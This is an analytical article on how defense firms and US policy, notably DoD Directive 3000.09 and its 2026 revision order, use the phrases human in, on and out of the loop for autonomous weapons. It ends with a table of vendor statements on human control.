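# Human in, on and out of the loop as terms in defense vendor marketing

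## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe a person's role in operating an automated machine. The terms come from engineering, and defense firms now apply them to armed drones, missiles and targeting software. The firms use them in place of a direct answer to whether a person decides what the weapon strikes.

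Vendors often don't fully explain what they mean by these terms. Helsing, a German firm, makes the HX-2, a strike drone with a range of up to 100 km. According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, an account of a press briefing by the firm's co-chief executive Niklas Köhler, Helsing regards the drone as a precision weapon "with an operator on the loop". A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the loop covers steering the drone or choosing what it attacks, or at which step between the first sighting and the impact the operator could come in.

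### The control loop and the kill chain

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, a cycle in which a machine measures something, decides how to respond, acts, and measures again. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and takes another reading. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) applies this idea to aircraft software and uses "in", "on" and "out of" to describe a person's position relative to the cycle. Military writers often divide the cycle into four parts (observe, orient, decide, act) and call it the OODA loop.

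An attack also follows a longer sequence, called the kill chain. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A person or machine notices a possible target (find), establishes where and what it is (fix), and keeps track of it as it moves (track). Targeting means choosing that object for attack and matching a weapon to it. Engaging means carrying out the strike. Assessing means checking whether the strike worked, after which the sequence may start again.

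The steps of this chain contain control loops that run at very different speeds. According to Köhler, the last three seconds of an HX-2 flight determine whether the drone hits its target, and in those seconds the software has to correct for wind, the target's movement and the drone's own speed within milliseconds. No person could react fast enough to take part in that loop. The decision to attack a vehicle the drone has found is slower, so a person can easily take part in it. One operator may therefore be in one loop, on another and out of a third during the same flight.

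A single label for a whole weapon hides which of its functions people control. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) separate a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. They observe that a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, while people do the targeting. They describe Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun as nearly the reverse, because its motion detectors pick out targets but it does not trigger on its own.

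### From steered missiles to three categories

In older usage, the loop was the steering loop, and "man in the loop" described a missile that a person guided onto its target by television. *AN/AWW-13 Advanced Data Link*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how this works. The missile's seeker, a camera in its nose, sends its picture back by radio. The operator turns the seeker by moving a stick in the cockpit, a pod under the aircraft transmits those movements to the missile, and the operator then marks the point to hit. The page applies the phrase to SLAM, a missile that took its data link from an earlier glide bomb, the Walleye.

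According to FlightGlobal, in the first full test of SLAM's successor, SLAM-ER, a US Navy F/A-18 launched the missile more than 110 km from the target. The pilot, by then 150 km away, moved a cursor to the aimpoint on a frozen infrared image, and the seeker locked on with 11 km left to fly. The US Navy lists "Man-In-The-Loop (MITL) control" among the main features of the missile, which entered service in June 2000.

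By contrast, the first Walleye, a bomb from 1967, steered itself after release. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*, the pilot locked the bomb's camera onto a target before releasing it, and the bomb steered by comparing the locked image with the camera's current view. Aircrews called it "fire and forget". A missile engineer of the time could have described the pilot as out of the loop because nobody steered the bomb after release, but most people who write about autonomous weapons today would say he was in the loop because he had picked the exact target.

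The Navy soon blurred the older meaning as well by applying "man in the loop" to a SLAM-ER missile that could guide itself in while the pilot watched. NAVAIR's *SLAM-ER Automatic Target Acquisition Takes Flight at NAS Pax River*, a news item from about the end of 2000, describes software added to the missile. Before takeoff, planners marked an aimpoint on a satellite image. In flight, the software matched that image against the seeker's view and showed the pilot where the aimpoint was. The pilot kept full "man-in-the-loop" control but could choose not to intervene and let the missile guide itself in.

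"On the loop" appears in the US Air Force plan of May 2009. Its planners expected that by 2047 computers would run through the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop in micro- or nanoseconds, too fast for a person to make each decision. "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", they wrote, meaning that people would monitor how machines carried out certain decisions. They added that political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions about machines making lethal decisions, and that people would keep the power to override a system or change its level of autonomy mid-mission.

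Elsewhere the plan uses "man on the loop" to mean supervisory control of unmanned aircraft, which covers flying as well as fighting. The US Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, but its officers kept the wording. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop". Baker meant that one pilot should oversee a fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft. He added that a human would still decide on airstrikes. A person would then be out of the loop for flying each drone, on the loop for overseeing the fleet and in the loop for airstrikes, so the terms are clear once the listener knows which loop is meant.

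The division into three categories appears in full in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that the campaigning organization wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report quotes the Air Force's sentence about humans moving "on the loop". Human Rights Watch did not claim the division as its own and presented it as one already in common use. What matters is that its definitions concern selecting targets and using force, with no mention of steering. In substance they are these:

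- Human in the loop: the machine does not strike until a person has chosen or approved the target.
- Human on the loop: the machine can select and strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the machine selects and strikes with no person approving or supervising.

Hobbs and Li define the terms for control engineering in general and explain when each arrangement is suitable. Having a human in the loop suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route. Having a human on the loop suits work in which human decisions may come too slowly, and leaving humans out of the loop suits places where regular contact with an operator is impossible. Their definition of "in the loop" is stricter than the one in *Losing Humanity* because it requires human approval for every action the machine takes. Read literally, it would exclude a drone that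 steers itself during its final dive, even if a person had approved the target.

### How experts match the terms to weapons

Problems arise when writers match these definitions, which seem clear enough on their own, to the Pentagon's own categories. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons let the operator halt an engagement. Autonomous weapons need no further operator intervention after activation.

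The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats "in the loop" as roughly the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" as closest to its operator-supervised category. A 2013 Human Rights Watch briefing paper on the Pentagon's rules also matched "on the loop" with supervised autonomous weapons. It matched "out of the loop" with "autonomous weapon system", but noted that the Pentagon's term also includes supervised weapons.

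*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, defines the terms differently, with "on the loop" meaning semi-autonomous and "out of the loop" meaning fully autonomous. Its example of an on-the-loop weapon is a self-aiming rifle that may decide when to fire, but only at a target that a person has selected. Under the 2012 definitions, that rifle has a human in the loop. The mismatch seems to arise because the scale in *Warfare* starts with less autonomy. Its in-the-loop weapon is a pistol, which fires only when someone pulls the trigger, so a weapon that controls just the timing of the shot already counts as on the loop.

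In a brochure, "on the loop" can describe weapons with different degrees of human control. Under the scheme in *Warfare*, the weapon fires only at targets a person has selected. Under the scheme in Just Security, it can select its own targets, and the person's role is to stop it.

Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, can be classed as having a human in the loop or out of it. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch describes an operator who receives a recommended response and must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. By that description a human is in the loop, because the weapon fires only on command. *Warfare* places Iron Dome out of the loop, on the ground that a person's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. It also places a sentry gun out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because once on it selects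 and engages targets by itself.

The disagreement is about whether a label should describe the controls a weapon has or what a person can do with them in the time available. Human Rights Watch partly shares the second view. It counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Its report cites the writer Peter W. Singer, who says the operator of C-RAM, an American gun that fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to override the machine. The second view is sensible, but it means nobody can apply the label from a specification sheet alone, because they also need to know the speed of the engagement and the operator's workload.

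Even careful users sometimes misuse these terms. In a statement dated a day after its briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) wrote that the Pentagon's directive for now required a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. But the same directive has a category for weapons that select and strike targets with only human supervision.

### One strike under three arrangements

In a hypothetical drone strike, a scout reports an enemy tank on a road, and a unit launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait over an area and destroys itself when it strikes. The drone flies to the road, where its software finds a vehicle in the camera picture, fixes its position, classifies it as a tank and tracks it as it drives. Up to this point, the in-, on- and out-of-the-loop arrangements can be identical, and no one needs to have done anything since the launch.

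With a human in the loop, the drone sends its picture to the operator and circles while it waits for an answer. The operator compares the picture with the scout's report and approves or rejects the target. If the operator approves, the drone steers itself as it dives, and the scout checks whether the drone has disabled the tank. If the operator never answers, the drone circles until its battery runs down.

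With a human on the loop, the operator sees the same picture next to a ten-second countdown. The drone dives to attack when the countdown ends unless the operator presses a stop button.

When a human is out of the loop, the drone sends no picture, or sends one to a screen that nobody is watching. It dives at whatever matches its stored description of a tank, without human approval.

Nearly all of the difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop falls at the "target" step, and the easiest test is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. A system with a human on the loop will strike and one with a human in the loop won't, whether the operator is silent because of agreement, distraction or a jammed radio.

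If the operator who approved the tank as a target can also call off the dive, the manufacturer can accurately advertise the same flight as having a human in the loop or on the loop. The operator is in the loop because the drone strikes nothing without approval, and on the loop because the drone flies, searches and dives by itself under the operator's supervision.

The HX-2 is close to a real example. According to UAS Vision, the drone receives a target's coordinates and description, the operator orders the launch, and the drone flies out and locates the target by itself. The operator then confirms that it is the right target, and the drone attacks. This operator is in the loop by the 2012 definitions, although UAS Vision describes the operator as "on" it. *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reported that company representatives stressed "human in the loop" control at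 the trade fair in early 2026. Meta-Defense (2025) described an operator "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. When Helsing (2024) launched the drone, co-founder Gundbert Scherf did not mention a loop and spoke instead of "full human control and oversight". None of these phrases specifies what happens to the confirmation step if the radio link fails. Janes inferred from the company's claims that the drone could then still search for, identify and engage targets.

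The HX-2 labels can be explained without bad faith, even though Just Security may well be right in asserting that contractors will often describe products in whatever terms win contracts. If Helsing wanted its drone to sound more tightly controlled, "on the loop" was an odd choice, since the procedure described at the briefing gives the operator more say than the phrase implies. Just Security reports a similar case, in which the American firm Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", while its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage.

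### Machine discretion

The labels mean different things to different speakers, so comparing weapons by machine discretion is more reliable. Machine discretion is the set of choices about what, where and when to strike that are left to the machine after the last human input. It has no unit, but its limits can be described by how many different objects the weapon could have struck, over how large an area and for how long.

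In the imaginary strike with a human in the loop, the last human input before the drone dives is the approval of one tank in plain view. The drone then has very little discretion, since it still has to steer but cannot choose the target, and impact follows within seconds. With a human on the loop who doesn't intervene, the last human input is the launch order. The drone may then strike anything on that stretch of road that its software classifies as a tank, at any time until the battery runs out. With a human out of the loop, the drone has the same discretion, but there is no supervisor who can withdraw it after launch.

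It makes sense for the definition to count only what the operator tells the machine, and to treat the chance of a veto as a separate fact about the weapon, one that depends on time, attention and a working radio link. A defender of supervised weapons could object that an attentive operator who lets the countdown run has also made a decision. An operator who studies the picture for ten seconds and leaves the button alone has exercised judgment, though a C-RAM operator with half a second probably has not. But an observer can't tell a deliberate choice not to veto from inattention, and the drone does the same thing in both cases.

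A weapon with a human in the loop can have more discretion than one without. The Walleye bomb of 1967 had no human in its steering loop after release, but it could not choose its target. A drone whose operator has approved "the tanks in that column" has a human in the loop and may still choose among a dozen vehicles.

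## What US policy means by "human judgment"

Some defense firms promise "human judgment" in their marketing without mentioning a loop. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The latest public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

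### The "select and engage" test

The directive classifies weapons by who or what selects the target after someone activates the weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target, and autonomous if it can both select and engage targets on its own. The autonomous category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let an operator halt an engagement.

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when software does almost every job in the kill chain except selecting the targets. The software may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

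In the imaginary tank strike, the drone that circles until the operator approves the tank is semi-autonomous. The drone that attacks after a ten-second countdown is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the drone that nobody watches is autonomous with no supervision.

### Why a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous

Suppose an aircrew picks up an enemy warship on radar, alone in open water, and launches an anti-ship missile at it from far away. The missile flies toward the ship's predicted position and switches on its seeker only as it gets close. The seeker covers a limited patch of sea, called its "acquisition basket", and the missile homes in on the ship it finds there. Nobody views the seeker's output or confirms the target before impact, and there may be no radio link to call the missile off.

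The directive's glossary lists "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch missiles of this kind as semi-autonomous if the military's tactics and procedures maximize the probability that the basket will hold only targets the operator selected. The aircrew carries out its choice of target by deciding where and when to launch. The category requires that a person choose the target beforehand, but not that anyone approve the moment of impact. It also allows for some error, since even the highest achievable probability may be less than certain.

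The same missile, with no change to its hardware, could fall into another category if used differently. If the crew fired it into a crowded strait to hit whichever warship it encountered first, no operator would have selected a target. "Enemy warships" is too general to count as a specific target group, although the directive leaves room for argument about how broad such a group may be. Just Security similarly describes weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but that militaries field as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone.

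### Senior review and its exemptions

Every weapon under the directive must pass testing, but only some autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve these weapons before formal development starts. The weapons need a second approval before the military fields them, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

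These officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that the plan for using it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also review the weapon. Before fielding, the officials need evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

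Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects ("materiel targets"), not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

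The tank-hunting drone with the countdown would need the review, because it attacks instead of defending. So would a base-defense gun that selected people as targets and fired on them by itself, even with a person supervising it. The drone that waits for approval would be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototypes or experiments. A firm can therefore build and demonstrate an autonomous weapon before any senior official has reviewed it. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he wrote the article to correct what he regards as myths about it.

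### The in-the-loop rule that officials cite

Horowitz thinks the most harmful myth may be that US policy requires a human in the loop. He says those words do not appear in DoD Directive 3000.09 and that the drafters left them out on purpose. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the press release for the 2023 version, doesn't mention a loop either. According to Horowitz, the policy requires an informed human decision before the use of force. Someone far from the strike can make that decision well in advance.

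Horowitz's main example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic and it engages them by itself. He argues that the commander who authorized the system and the operator who switched it over have both exercised judgment, although neither approves individual shots.

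He then imagines a missile with an AI seeker, for use where radio links don't work. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile finds its own target, which no human can veto. Horowitz compares this with the AIM-120, an existing air-to-air missile, and sees a smarter seeker as the only difference. The comparison is fair on accountability, since an identifiable person orders the launch in both cases, but less convincing on machine discretion. A pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at a particular aircraft, whereas the imagined missile looks for a target after launch.

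In another of his cases, a commander sends an uncrewed combat aircraft on a mission against enemy bombers, and the aircraft launches missiles at the bombers it identifies. Horowitz counts the commander's order as the human judgment here too. "Human judgment" can therefore mean a pilot's decision to attack one particular aircraft or a standing permission to attack a whole class of aircraft.

Officials nonetheless still describe the policy as an in-the-loop rule. In June 2026, a Defense Department official said in a statement for the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Human Rights Watch had made much the same mistake about the directive in 2013.

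Horowitz has two explanations. Senior leaders in a very large organization sometimes say things that don't match its policy, and "the loop" can refer to different levels of a military operation. Somebody always approves the mission and sends the forces, so there is always a human in the loop at that level. The official's statement may be true in this sense, but it would be equally true of an artillery barrage. It is wrong about individual strikes, because the directive provides for weapons that need no operator once activated.

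Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

### How much "appropriate" rules out

US officials have openly defended the vagueness of the standard. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US Mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible, because the right level of human judgment changes with the setting in which a weapon operates. The relevant factors include the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes a similar reading from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. In Sayler's view, the directive requires human involvement in deciding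 how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate autonomously.

There is a good practical case for letting the required level of human judgment vary by weapon. Requiring approval for every shot would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode and leave ships open to the attacks it is meant to stop. But a rule loose enough to allow that mode would be far too loose for an autonomous tank, which might meet many kinds of targets in many different surroundings. Horowitz expects such a tank to need much more human oversight, and he thinks it is easier to show that software can recognize ships or aircraft than that it can identify combatants. He reports that the US government opposes the rival phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided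 weapons receive.

The objection is that a standard this flexible excludes very little. Horowitz himself writes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that its review criteria restate requirements every weapon must already meet. If a decision to launch can count as appropriate judgment, it is hard to name a weapon that would fail on that ground alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

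This seems right about the phrase but less so about the directive as a whole, whose other requirements are more concrete. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get more input from its operator. Trained operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and to switch its functions on and off. A drone that spent days searching for tanks outside the area its commander had set would fail these requirements, however "human judgment" is interpreted.

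The law often relies on vague standards such as "reasonable care", which acquire meaning over many cases as courts explain in public how they apply them. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how its review applies to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore have no comparable body of decisions to learn from. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct official statement that it had not.

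### What a vendor's claim of compliance tells a reader

A weapon in any of the three categories can comply with Directive 3000.09, so a reader can't infer from a claim of compliance that an operator selects the targets or can stop a strike. The reader also can't tell whether senior officials approved the weapon, found it exempt or waived the review.

A manufacturer also can't achieve compliance alone, because the directive binds the Pentagon's own organizations. The military services have to test the weapon, train its operators and write the tactics for using it, and those tactics can determine which category the weapon falls into, as they do for the anti-ship missile. A firm can supply suitable controls and limits on time and area, but it can't promise how a unit will use them, and a foreign army that buys the weapon will operate it under its own rules.

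Even so, if the claim is accurate, the operator gets clear feedback on what the system is doing and has a procedure for deactivating its functions, and the weapon has some way of keeping to the limits its commander set. A claim that a weapon is "semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09" is more useful, because it commits the firm to saying that an operator selects every target or specific target group. The directive also calls for Pentagon guidance requiring officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. For a weapon the US military is buying, a reader could reasonably ask whether that document or a senior approval exists.

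### The 2026 order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and requires him to review the directive every year after that. The update must fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and limiting vendors' power over systems the military depends on.

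The memorandum's public text does not use the words "human judgment." It does use "controllability," defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving its targets. This wording supports only limited conclusions, because the memorandum covers AI across the whole national security system, most of which does not involve firing weapons, and it does not instruct anyone to drop the existing standard.

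A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite, including any change that would curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Gallego (2026) put six questions and asked for answers by June 26. They concerned:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations
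- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights
- how it was balancing speed against the danger that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting the wrong people
- what safeguards protect civilians in host nations
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons in their territory
- which staff work on reducing civilian harm

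None of the six asks what "appropriate" means or at what point a person must decide. Gallego had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He suggested that Congress write into law the human role in decisions about force.

No public revision had appeared by the September deadline or by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to check a vendor's claim against. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued with fielding. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander for a new drone headquarters by January 7, 2027, and to begin the command's initial operations by October 1.

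### What Congress has required and proposed

So far, Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report what it does under the directive. Basumallik and colleagues trace these requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive and identify the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

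The drafts for 2027 go further. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law along with the existing review process. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, and could not use AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

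O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision, championed by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. A statute would bind whoever rewrites the directive. But the standard the provision repeats has never required a person to approve each strike, and NOTUS notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

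The requirement for a way to intervene might matter more than the famous phrase. Read literally, it would be a problem for Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, and perhaps for some fire-and-forget weapons already in service. Much would depend on the final definitions and exceptions.

The House committee's draft is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force, but it does not specify how much the machine may decide.

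According to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government, the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, and the Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46. Senators could still take the committee's text into negotiations with the House, which were about to begin in mid-September. Public reporting showed no final bill by early December.

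## What defense firms say about human control

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon classifies weapons but doesn't govern how manufacturers describe them, so firms choose their own words. Two groups of researchers have collected those words systematically. PAX, a Dutch peace organization, surveyed 50 arms producers in 2019, and the academics Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023. Both collections are too old to show what a particular firm claims today, but they record how the industry's wording developed.

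### The PAX survey of 50 arms producers

PAX helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and favors a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), PAX began its selection of the 50 firms with companies that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Defense News both ranked among the 20 largest arms producers. It then added lower-ranked firms that were active in uncrewed systems, and about a dozen small specialists. PAX picked many of the firms because it already thought them relevant, so the survey can't show how common any policy is across the industry.

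PAX asked each firm whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or their key components, and whether it had a policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to them. The questionnaire defined these weapons as ones that can "autonomously select and attack targets without meaningful human control". Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, so a firm could answer "no" to the first question in good faith while working on a weapon that PAX would have counted. Northrop Grumman used almost exactly the questionnaire's wording to deny developing such weapons, and added that it had no policy specifically on the subject.

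Eleven firms replied, and eight of them answered the questions. The Israeli firm Elbit Systems wrote that it could not provide more than its published information, and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) declined to take part. Northrop Grumman was the only American firm to reply, although four of the world's five largest arms producers were American.

PAX then graded all 50 firms, including the 39 that had not replied. It rated 4 as "best practice", 16 as "medium concern" and 30 as "high concern". It rated a firm "high concern" if the firm worked on relevant technology and had not given a meaningful answer, and "medium concern" if the firm had not answered but PAX knew of no such work. The "high concern" firms included Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Elbit, IAI and the Turkish drone maker STM.

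For a firm in a relevant line of business, not answering PAX's questions was enough to be rated "high concern". Slijper says the report draws no conclusions from how autonomous the products seem to be. PAX gave this rating to the Chinese aerospace firm CASC, which may never have seen the questions, because PAX's email to it bounced and its website had no contact form. Grading this way has some merit, since a firm that sells such technology can reasonably be expected to say where it draws the line. But the 30 high-concern firms are those that didn't explain themselves to PAX, so the figure is not a count of firms that make weapons without human control.

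Answers that received the top grade also varied widely in quality. The Italian firm Leonardo said its position was in line with recognized standards of both "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-the-loop". Because Leonardo named both, its answer leaves unclear whether a person approves each target.

QinetiQ, a British firm with the same grade, was more definite. Its policy forbids developing any system that can fire a weapon without human intervention, and the firm also said that only trained military personnel could decide on targets and firing for its armed robot, Titan Strike. But the policy does not bind QinetiQ's customers. The firm's American branch helped develop Titan, a ground robot whose operating system accepts extra software to make it more autonomous.

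The Estonian firm Milrem, another of the four, makes a small tracked vehicle called THeMIS. Milrem told PAX that its work on autonomy concerned only driving, and that the vehicle could not select targets by itself. But other companies supply the guns and missiles mounted on it. When PAX asked about those, a spokesperson was less specific, replying that Milrem chooses partners who share its values.

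Slijper also claims that arms producers used "autonomous" and "fully autonomous" as selling points for years, and that many began to write "human in the loop" or "human control" in their product descriptions after campaigners and diplomats took up the subject. The claim is based on observation, not a count, and not all of the report's examples support it. Lockheed Martin fits the pattern, since it called its LRASM anti-ship missile "autonomous" until 2014.

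BAE Systems' wording became looser while the industry was supposedly adopting the language of the loop. In 2018 the British firm told Facing Finance, a German campaign group, that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. A year later it told PAX that it supported its customers' view that "there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper notes that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control".

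### A catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

After the survey, Daan Kayser of PAX examined ten weapons more closely, four of them loitering munitions, in Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022). It reports that more companies in more countries were making uncrewed weapons with increasingly autonomous functions, and that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had a greater presence.

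*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines only loitering munitions. It covers 24 from ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. Bode and Watts chose them to cover established makers, newer ones and weapons used in recent wars. They also included a few designs that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out Iranian drones such as the Shahed-136, partly because they had too little data and partly because it was unclear whether these drones are loitering munitions.

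*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) records what each weapon can do by itself during an attack, what the operator controls in targeting, and to what extent the weapon flies itself. It draws on brochures, press releases, news reports, older databases and social media. Where possible, it relies first on material from manufacturers and defense ministries, because press reports may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. This preference makes sense for a drone's range or weight, but it is more problematic for human control because it makes the manufacturer the main source on the point in doubt.

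Advertising for most of the 24 weapons promised a human in the loop. For a majority, the makers or other sources also described an "abort" or "wave-off" function, which lets the operator call off a strike if, say, a civilian walks into view. All 24 seemed to have some automated navigation. At least eight, including the Switchblade 300 and 600 from the American firm AeroVironment and the Drone 40 from the Australian firm DefendTex, also seemed to have software for recognizing targets or objects.

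Bode and Watts acknowledge that they had neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them, and that they could not find out under what rules armies operate them. They also found that sources use "autonomy" in vague and sometimes contradictory ways. Evidence on individual weapons can be thin. For example, their entry on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which hunts radars, relies on outside analysts for information about human control. These analysts suggest that the weapon could possibly operate without a human in the loop.

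Their conclusions somewhat overstate the evidence, both for human control and for autonomy. They write that most of the manufacturers "clearly require" a person to inspect and approve specific targets, but they have shown only that most advertise this. They also write that the munitions they examined appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human intervention, but they list only eight with recognition software and a few that home in on radar signals. It is safer to conclude that in 2023 most makers of these weapons were telling buyers that a person approves each target.

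### Fifteen statements and the steps they name

A firm's statement is more useful if it specifies which step of the kill chain a person controls. These fifteen statements date from 2017 to 2024.

| Firm and product | Date | Words used | Step kept for a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB Group (Poland), Warmate | 2017 | "autonomous attack mode on selected target[s]" | Target | Bode and Watts |
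| BAE Systems (UK) | 2018 | "there should always be a 'human in the loop'" | Engage | Slijper |
| Elbit (Israel), SkyStriker | 2018 | "locate, acquire and strike operator-designated targets" | Target | Bode and Watts |
| DefendTex (Australia) | 2019 | not "without authorisation and confirmation from the human" | Target and engage | Bode and Watts |
| Sikorsky (US), Black Hawk | 2019 | "A pilot is 100% in the loop" | None; concerns flying | Slijper |
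| Leonardo (Italy) | 2019 | "must be subject to supervision and human control" | None | Slijper |
| Milrem (Estonia) | 2019 | "human control should always be maintained over all defense systems" | None | Slijper |
| QinetiQ (UK) | 2019 | bans "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention" | Engage | Slijper |
| Arquus (France) | 2019 | "under no circumstance a weapon could autonomously open fire" | Engage | Slijper |
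| Thales (France) | 2019 | "humans always remain in control" | None | Slijper |
| AeroVironment (US), Switchblade | 2020 | "one can simply designate a target" | Target | Bode and Watts |
| IAI (Israel), Harop | By 2023 | operator "uses the video image to select a target, and to attack it" | Target and engage | Bode and Watts |
| IAI (Israel), Harpy | By 2023 | "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon" | None | Watts and Bode |
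| Helsing (Germany), HX-2 | 2024 | "full human control and oversight" | None | Helsing's launch announcement |
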